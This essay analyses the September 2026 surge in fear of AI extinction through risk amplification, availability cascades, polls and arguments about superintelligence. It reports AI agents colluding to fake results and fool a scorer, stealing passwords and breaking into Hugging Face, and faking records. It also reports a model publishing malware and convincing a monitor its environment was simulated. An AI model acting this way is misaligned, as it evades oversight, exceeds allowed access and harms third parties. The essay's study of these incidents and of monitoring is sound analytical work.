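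The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is offered as evidence. A warning is weaker evidence if the person would probably have given it even without a real danger, as with experts who sound the alarm over harmless technologies. An insider's warning about AI should therefore count for less if films, dread or the company of other worried people would have prompted it anyway. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* is therefore right to question the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. A sceptic's reassurance should also count for less if the sceptic would have offered it whatever the evidence was.

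None of this affects an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from one popular podcast, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Knowing why either man finds his view appealing would not settle those questions.

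## How warnings spread and who gains from them

The habits of mind that make AI extinction easy to believe cannot explain why the fear surged in September 2026, because those habits had not changed since August. Social scientists have two well-known models of how alarm about a risk grows as people pass it on. Both models predate today's AI companies, so nobody developed them to discredit this fear.

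### The amplification of risk

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation probably killed nobody, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and turned many people against nuclear power. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain how an event that does so little direct harm can have such large effects. Their model runs roughly as follows:

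1. An event, or a report of one, sends out signals about a risk.
2. "Stations" pick up the signals. They include scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and people's own friends. Each station keeps some of the information, interprets it and passes on a new version.
3. People respond. Their response depends on mental shortcuts, on the groups they belong to, on what the event suggests about the future, and on whether a place or product has acquired a stigma.
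4. The responses have effects of their own, such as lost sales, protests and new laws.
5. Other people notice those effects, and the process starts again further out, like ripples in a pond.

Switzerland once recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than 25 percent.

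At the second step, alarm grows if there is a lot of information, or if the information is disputed by experts, dramatised or full of powerful symbols. At the third, much depends on what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider worry because people understand trains, while a small accident in a laboratory that few people understand can alarm a whole country because it suggests that worse is coming. Their examples of events with high signal value include an official's resignation "in conscience", which suggests to the public that managers are hiding something.

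Experimental evidence supports the second step. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and had each person pass a message to the next. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially on topics that people dread. Showing people the original information again did not undo this.

Kasperson and colleagues also describe the reverse process, attenuation, in which people worry too little about familiar dangers such as smoking. They deny that there is any "true" risk for society to distort, because they count lost trust and lost business as part of the risk. This definition makes sense for Three Mile Island but is less helpful for extinction. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone does not depend on how people talk about it, unless the talk changes what they build.

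### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a belief can become dominant in a society even though few people have checked it. Repeating a claim makes it easier to recall, which Tversky and Kahneman call availability. The claim then seems more plausible, so people repeat it again.

Part of this is an informational cascade, in which people who know little rely on what others seem to believe. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether a chemical is dangerous, the hints are right 60 percent of the time, and people speak in turn. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own hint says "safe", because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the chemical is in fact harmless, the chance that the first two hints are both wrong is

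0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent,

and a thousand people may then repeat a mistake that rests on two hints. None of them has been irrational.

The other part is a reputational cascade. People endorse a claim, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they want approval. Doubters then hear fewer and fewer people who share their doubts, and begin to wonder what they have missed. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", but think that many of them, perhaps most, believe what they say.

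Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local papers printed frightening stories. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began taking a petition door to door. She urged neighbours to report every possible symptom to doctors, and her group planned to take coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. The governor, who was fighting for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it. President Carter ordered another 700 families relocated, and Congress passed a $1.6 billion law to clean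 up waste sites.

Reviewers later rejected the chromosome study, and Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the waste was a significant danger. But later research for New York State found somewhat more premature births and birth defects than expected among the residents' children, so even this example is less clear than it looked in 1999.

A cascade can also do good by breaking a silence about a real problem. Marc Andreessen's *Availability Cascades* rightly concludes that nobody can judge a topic's importance from the size of its cascade or from the absence of one.

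### Eight days in September

Jacob Coxon was 27 and little known when he announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. Two days later, *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Evan Hubinger's reply, in which he put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, drew over 10 million views, and their colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees tended to be the most worried, according to International Business Times. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect. The US senator Bernie Sanders told the same programme that only a "moron" would ignore experts who said such things.

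This follows Kasperson's model closely. The warning began with a resignation on grounds of conscience, and social media, broadcasters and politicians each filtered it and passed on a version. Few headlines included Hubinger's caveat about present models or Coxon's statement to CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" right now, though Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the caveat in full. The science writer Ball (2026) complains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more.

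Some of it also looks like an informational cascade. Sanders said he was relying on the experts. Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company and presumably knew the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had investigated separately. Hinton is more independent because he had been warning of extinction since 2023, but on *Newsnight* he endorsed someone else's number.

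It is harder to say whether reputational pressure discouraged warnings or encouraged them. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, the distortion came before September, and his resignation made it easier for people to say what they already thought. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, sees pressure in the other direction. She objects to who was treated as an expert in this news cycle, and Prospect adds that journalists ignored critics of the industry or put them in a "sceptics box".

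The political response was quick and divided. Elon Musk and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the warnings, while members of both parties argued over how to add safeguards without falling behind China, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Los Angeles Times column describes politicians rushing to propose laws.

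### What the public thought

The same Express Tribune report covers a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The firm asked 2,064 American adults online about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent thought the risk "significant" and 26 percent thought it moderate, a total of 63 percent. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Forty-eight percent said AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue.

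A "moderate" risk might mean 1 percent to one person and 40 percent to another, and the question had no deadline. Even so, about one American in six gave an answer far gloomier than Hubinger's.

In YouGov's poll of October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, 53 percent already said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That question differs too much from the later one to measure the change between them, but the results suggest that a good deal of the worry seen in September existed before he resigned.

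CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll report updated on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it. This position is milder than the pause in the *Politico* poll, perhaps because CBS offered slowing as a separate choice.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figure was 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same three years of progress in AI, so if the evidence alone had changed people's minds, concern would probably have risen in both.

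Kasperson and colleagues would expect a split like this once a risk becomes part of a political conflict, because people interpret new information through the groups they belong to. Trump made AI development an economic priority, which may have reassured conservatives and worried liberals. The fear is not inherently liberal, since conservatives were slightly more worried in 2023. The split is also only partial, with 60 percent of Trump voters in the *Politico* poll seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters.

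### Did the incidents cause the alarm?

A simpler explanation is that recent incidents had alarmed people. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that Coxon himself called the attack a "warning shot". Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems without permission.

The timing suggests that this is not a full explanation. The public knew about the main incidents weeks before 8 September, and Coxon added a resignation and a prediction. But amplification does not explain everything either. Hinton, who is far more famous than Coxon, left Google in 2023 with much the same message, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book making a similar case in 2025. Neither event set off a reaction quite like the one in September 2026. Prospect suggests that Coxon's posts were a "final straw"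 after growing unease about the pace of AI, which seems about right. The incidents gave people a reason to take the next warning seriously, and Coxon's resignation then gave them a person to quote.

People also disagreed about what the July attack showed. Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left its model a route to the internet. In her view, the attack showed poor security. Someone who agrees with her can still worry about AI, because most accounts of how it might go wrong include careless companies.

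### The charge that doom is marketing

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's wildest claims about its products but presents them as threats instead of promises. On this view, a critic who warns that chatbots will soon outwit humanity helps to market them, intentionally or not. Ball similarly thinks alarm "might even become a kind of salesmanship", but he thinks Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith.

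Others suspect a commercial motive. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Luccioni and LaCroix think alarm helps the companies raise money, because the prospect of catastrophe justifies investing in a safer version of the same technology. They add that it can bring favourable regulation. A giant company can bear licensing requirements and compliance costs that may put a small rival out of business, and rules that require special expertise give insiders more authority.

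Prestige is another possible reward. Prospect argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so clever. Some of the money outside the companies is charitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) says that predictions of doom shape funding priorities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with donations. A research group that depends on such donations has a reason to keep presenting the danger as large.

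The obvious reply is that the fear is much older than the companies, though they may still find it useful.

Coxon also had little financial reason to promote Anthropic. He told Axios that the company's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest and that he had left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He may have gained fame, but not from a rise in Anthropic's value. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. The warnings are also odd as advertising, since Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is unlikely to attract a bank that wants reliable software.

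The theory about regulation has a problem too. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a safety bill passed by California's legislature that spared small companies by covering only models costing more than $100 million to train. A company spreading fear to burden its smaller rivals should have liked such a bill. OpenAI's opposition does not prove that its warnings were sincere, and a critic could say that it wanted a reputation for caution without the rules.

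Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its commitment to safety than its statements are. Anthropic has said that it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but the test is whether it delays a profitable model when its competitors do not. A pause that binds the whole industry is weaker evidence, because the leading company would keep its lead.

The warnings to investors are harder to interpret. In September, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus mentioned "existential risks to humanity". The Los Angeles Times column offers three explanations: prudence, since the chief executive had already said as much; "doom-bragging" about the product's power; and a wish to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. Prudence seems the most likely. American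 investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's managers believe it, since including it had almost no downside for them.

In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who issue these warnings believe them, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Most of the people who spoke in September probably were sincere, though that doesn't make them right. Marketing may still explain why companies tolerate such talk from their staff.

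### Who gains from dismissing the risk

Critics seldom apply the same test to those who call the danger imaginary. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI companies, and strict safety rules would lower the value of those investments. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" alongside one text from MIRI and one from DAIR, an institute that studies the present harms of AI. They found that Andreessen often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and treats optimism as a moral duty. The comparison covers only one text from each camp, so it cannot show how typical any of them is, but it does show that optimists also tell confident stories about the future.

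Yann LeCun spent years as a senior scientist at Meta and then founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he benefits if people think those models are a dead end. Trump wants the economic growth that AI might bring. Academic critics of AI companies have less money at stake, but they also compete for attention, grants and book sales, and a public worried about extinction has less attention left for their subject.

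These interests do not make the people who dismiss the warnings wrong. Almost everyone who knows enough about AI to have a useful opinion has some stake in it. The largest financial stakes probably belong to people who gain from reassurance, because investors as a group lose if governments stop the technology. So anyone who discounts the warnings because of the financial interests behind them should discount Andreessen's reassurance at least as heavily.

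### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, argues that governments that regulate "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain with 10,800 people, a figure from a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. Everyone then said how worried they were about various risks.

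Extinction stories do not seem to crowd out other worries. People who read catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Their concern about present harms stayed high and still exceeded their worry about catastrophe. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

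That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But the participants read a few headlines, while the public in September 2026 had weeks of coverage. The experiments also measured what individuals worry about, which has no fixed limit, unlike space on a newspaper's front page or time in a parliament's schedule. Stilgoe's complaint is mainly about what governments do.

People who want the public to act may have their own reason to talk about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to engage the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the story to their own lives. Concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning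 organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. They published ten months before Coxon resigned, and his posts showed that extinction can get people's attention. It is not yet clear whether those 100 million people will stay engaged after the coverage stops.

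## Whether superintelligence differs from every technology feared before

Who gains from a warning does not show whether it is right. Nor does the fate of earlier alarms, if superintelligence is unlike anything people feared before. People who believe it is different give five main reasons: it may pursue goals of its own; it may outdo people at nearly everything and speed up its own development; its builders warn against it; nobody has calculated an upper limit on the risk; and there may be no second attempt if the first goes wrong. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and much of it dates from 2026.

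### Machines with ends of their own

Living things are a closer parallel to superintelligence than bombs are, because a bomb does nothing until someone uses it. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads left most of the beetles alone and spread across the north of the country. The biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA feared something similar from bacteria. But a toad cannot plan a way around the measures meant to contain it, as a superintelligence might.

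AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps in a long task, did roughly that in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit one particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an independent report describe what happened instead. Two staff members of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, wrote the independent report with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The main events were these:

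1. Many agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that nobody can break 30 to 40 percent of the programs through the specified flaw, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.
2. Agents that were stuck found a storage service for software that all of them could reach, and began leaving messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.
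3. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But some had read the published description of the test, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got the flag.
4. They tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. One found passwords for Hugging Face exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents joined the break-in that followed.

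OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

Words like "concluded" describe what the agents wrote in their working notes, which may not fully explain what they did. Still, Wijk and colleagues found from the notes that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and had joined anyway. One held back until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and a few refused to take part. This evidence corrects the early impression given by Fortune (2026), which reported in late July that the models may not even have considered the work cheating.

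Rich Mogull, an analyst at the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, thought the talk of a rogue AI was misleading. He argued in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026) that the system was pursuing the objective it had been given and had not turned on anyone. The law professor Kate Klonick blamed the company. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

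OpenAI's findings support much of Klonick's case. The company had not applied the protections it gives to customers. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had monitored the written reasoning of many of its models before July, but not in these tests. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

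But Klonick was writing in July, before either report. She concluded that the models got out because someone had left the door open, which explains how they could get out but not why they did. Mogull's title is not quite right either, because the instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during training, and that training had then reinforced it. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

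Other incidents support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A faulty network can't explain those actions, although the model was again running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

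In July Anthropic had also disclosed three break-ins by its own models and called them closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September it withdrew that assessment and added a fourth case. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public site during a hacking exercise that was supposed to be a simulation, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that nothing around it was real. To test this, researchers restarted it from points in the record and edited what it saw to make the signs of a real target clearer. It mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning" and recklessness.

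Developers had already reported milder cases in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In one, an Anthropic model called price-fixing in a simulated business unethical, then found excuses for doing it. In another, a model searched a computer's running programs for users' passwords.

In the July attack, poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, and misalignment explains why they broke in once they could. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected passwords and access that might help the group. The paperclip story depends on an AI gathering resources in this way, because resources are useful for almost any goal.

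The agents' goals came from the tasks they were given, though. The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise. Nobody has shown that a model had a lasting goal of its own that it would pursue in any setting. The investigation did not cover whether the OpenAI agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Some of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and the investigators admit that they cannot rule out that it misled them.

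### Better than people, and better at building AI

Machines have outdone people at particular tasks for centuries, and technology has long helped to improve itself. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept this parallel but argue that AI may take over a far larger share of the work. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks.

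They cite AI's growing role in AI research. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also says that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The best systems can now finish AI research tasks that take an expert hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that took seconds.

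These figures need some care because Anthropic measured its own work, and writing 80 percent of the code does not mean making 80 percent of the progress. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. The systems also cheat and misreport what they have done, so people have to check their work.

Good made the larger claim that AI research could keep speeding itself up, unless the gains shrink too quickly with each round. Chan and colleagues use a number called *r*, the returns to research effort, to compare how fast an automated research workforce would grow with how fast new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1.

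A study of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and the limited data available suggest that an explosion driven purely by software is impossible if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however capable its designers are. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and one slow step can delay the rest. Chan and colleagues present evidence on each obstacle and acknowledge that some of it is mixed or indirect.

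Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the loop is now. Their model asks what happens to the pace of discovery when AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. There is a direct effect, because each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. There is also an effect through AI itself, because more efficient algorithms produce more capable systems, which then help with the research. Progress accelerates without any extra people or computers if

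direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1,

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in its cause. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, which is why they have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues then expressed this threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents. If those percentages stayed constant, a ten-point improvement would multiply research productivity by

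1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4,

whereas the loop would sustain itself only at

1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.0.

So AI is already making AI research a good deal faster, but not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the 9 percent has been rising, and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes a bolder forecast. It titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

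Even a self-sustaining loop might produce something narrower than a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" ability at improving algorithms from the "broad" abilities that matter in the rest of the economy, and the narrow kind could advance quickly without the others. An AI can test a change to its own code in minutes, but in biology it would often have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment.

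Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think that intelligence has no single scale and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They also think that chance limits performance at many real tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

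*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale by citing a joke paper, which gave a mock proof that machines could never be larger than humans. Size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a person and much thinner, but a jumbo jet is still plainly larger than a person. The group also sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should happen to lie at the human level. Specially selected amateurs have forecast better than professional pundits, and combining many forecasts then brought further gains.

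The rebuttal seems right that the concept is coherent. We could recognise a system that did nearly all intellectual work far better than the best humans, even if its scores were uneven. But a coherent idea can still be impossible to build, and earlier technologies don't help much in judging whether this one is. Chess programs have far surpassed humans, while forecasters still struggle to predict the weather more than about two weeks ahead.

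### Builders who warn against their own work

Some AI developers say that what they are building might kill everyone. Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, did something similar. In 1939 he helped persuade the American government to look into an atomic bomb. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues on the project petitioned President Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. In a 1950 radio discussion, he described how hydrogen bombs could spread enough radioactive dust to kill everyone on Earth. The Asilomar biologists went further in one respect by stopping their own experiments first.

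The situation in AI is somewhat different, because Szilard moved into biology after the war, while the heads of AI companies are still building and selling the technology. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which says that losing control of AI could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. Klonick is suspicious of such warnings from people who sell the technology. She writes that OpenAI's apology for the July attack "doubles as an advertisement", because it made the models sound so powerful.

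The later reports make that explanation less convincing, because a company that wanted only to advertise its models' power would have had little reason to publish its own mistakes. Anthropic's first account of its break-ins was too reassuring, and its more careful study made its models look worse. OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen signs of trouble in May. It also let unpaid outsiders read over a thousand transcripts, though it could remove confidential material from their report.

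Builders can also be sincere and wrong, as the biologists probably were about the danger of their experiments. Builders' warnings are most useful when they include evidence that only insiders can see, such as records of internal tests. An insider's opinion without such evidence is much less useful. This claimed difference is the weakest of the five, because nearly all of it was already true of nuclear weapons.

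### No calculation to limit the risk

Physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere because they knew what would have to happen for the fire to spread.

The nearest thing to this for AI is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, which also asks whether a process can feed itself. Their numbers even give a similar margin:

15 percent / 9 percent ≈ 1.7,

compared with the physicists' worst case of about 1.6. The resemblance is only superficial, however. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated every uncertain quantity in the direction of disaster and were still above 1. The 9 percent is a rough central estimate, based partly on how much faster engineers are reported to work with AI, and it is going up. Nitrogen does not become more flammable each year. And even a perfect calculation of this kind would say only whether AI progress could run away. It would not say what the resulting systems would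 do to people.

Developers cannot fill the gap by testing a model before release. Anthropic's checks did not reveal misalignment this serious in Mythos 5. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has now added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain. Chan and colleagues say that recent systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

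Many serious risks, including nuclear war, have no such calculation, so the lack of one is not evidence that AI is especially dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, they argue, because more observations would not remove the uncertainty.

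The AI Futures Project does not think disagreement among forecasters sets superintelligence apart from nuclear war. Forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too, and one fact, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle that question as well. The group also recalls the first days of March 2020, when some people mistakenly waited for proof before worrying about Covid-19, because the worst forecasts depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread.

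The group's general point holds, although Covid-19 is a convenient example because that warning came true and people had seen pandemics before. If nobody knows whether a risk is zero, treating it as zero needs its own defence. Research might one day show that misalignment cannot become catastrophic, just as measurements ruled out an asteroid impact. Nobody has done that research yet, and the 2026 incidents have made such a result look harder to reach.

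Physicists calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere and that a collider would not create a dangerous black hole. No comparable calculation exists for AI, but none exists for nuclear war or the worst versions of nuclear winter either. The lack of such a calculation removes a reason for confidence without showing that the danger is large.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

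People have usually made dangerous machines safe by learning from their failures. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state wrote rules for boilers two years later, and American engineers then developed a national code. This approach works because most people survive each accident and can write rules to prevent the next one. If a superintelligence took control and would not give it back, people would no longer be able to do that.

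A second article from the Cloud Security Alliance compares the 2026 incidents to industrial accidents. On that view, developers can learn from them at a time when the harm is still small. AI companies have clearly made some corrections. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the software raises a severe alert, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so less often, but still about 30 percent of the time.

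The same events also show how a correction can fail. An OpenAI team noticed agents posting messages in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the storage service, and the security team repaired it, removed exposed passwords and unknowingly wiped the message board. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so the tests started again. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages, and within days they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI wasted its second attempt because those in charge closed the security holes they knew about without recognising what the episode implied about the agents' behaviour.

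One of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, but later warnings could well be harder to interpret. Investigators learned most of what they know from the agents' written reasoning, and in at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record of what they did. These were small trials meant to fool the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but the same technique could be used for that. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that nothing was real convinced the monitor too.

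### Slow adoption and fast laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more time to correct mistakes than this suggests. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting people to use them, which is slow. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Organisations that can be sued or shamed for such errors tend to be careful. Similar caution is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, as developers could not let them crash in order to learn.

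Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades, and they expect people to stay in charge and spend more of their working time supervising it. They recommend auditing and monitoring AI systems and giving each one only the access it needs.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious users, but the boldest ones will set the pace. In one survey, 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having planned it. Narayanan and Kapoor had a partial answer to figures like these, which is that many people try a tool without depending on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

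The rebuttal is stronger when applied to AI companies themselves, because they face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as it works. If the dangerous changes happen inside these companies, slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters. In the July attack, for example, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, so slow adoption by the public offered no protection.

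Kapoor and Narayanan have since made a similar concession about criminals in a May 2026 essay on their website, *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm, so their confidence about deliberate misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up. By the same reasoning, a misaligned system would not have to wait either. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that agents can now work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

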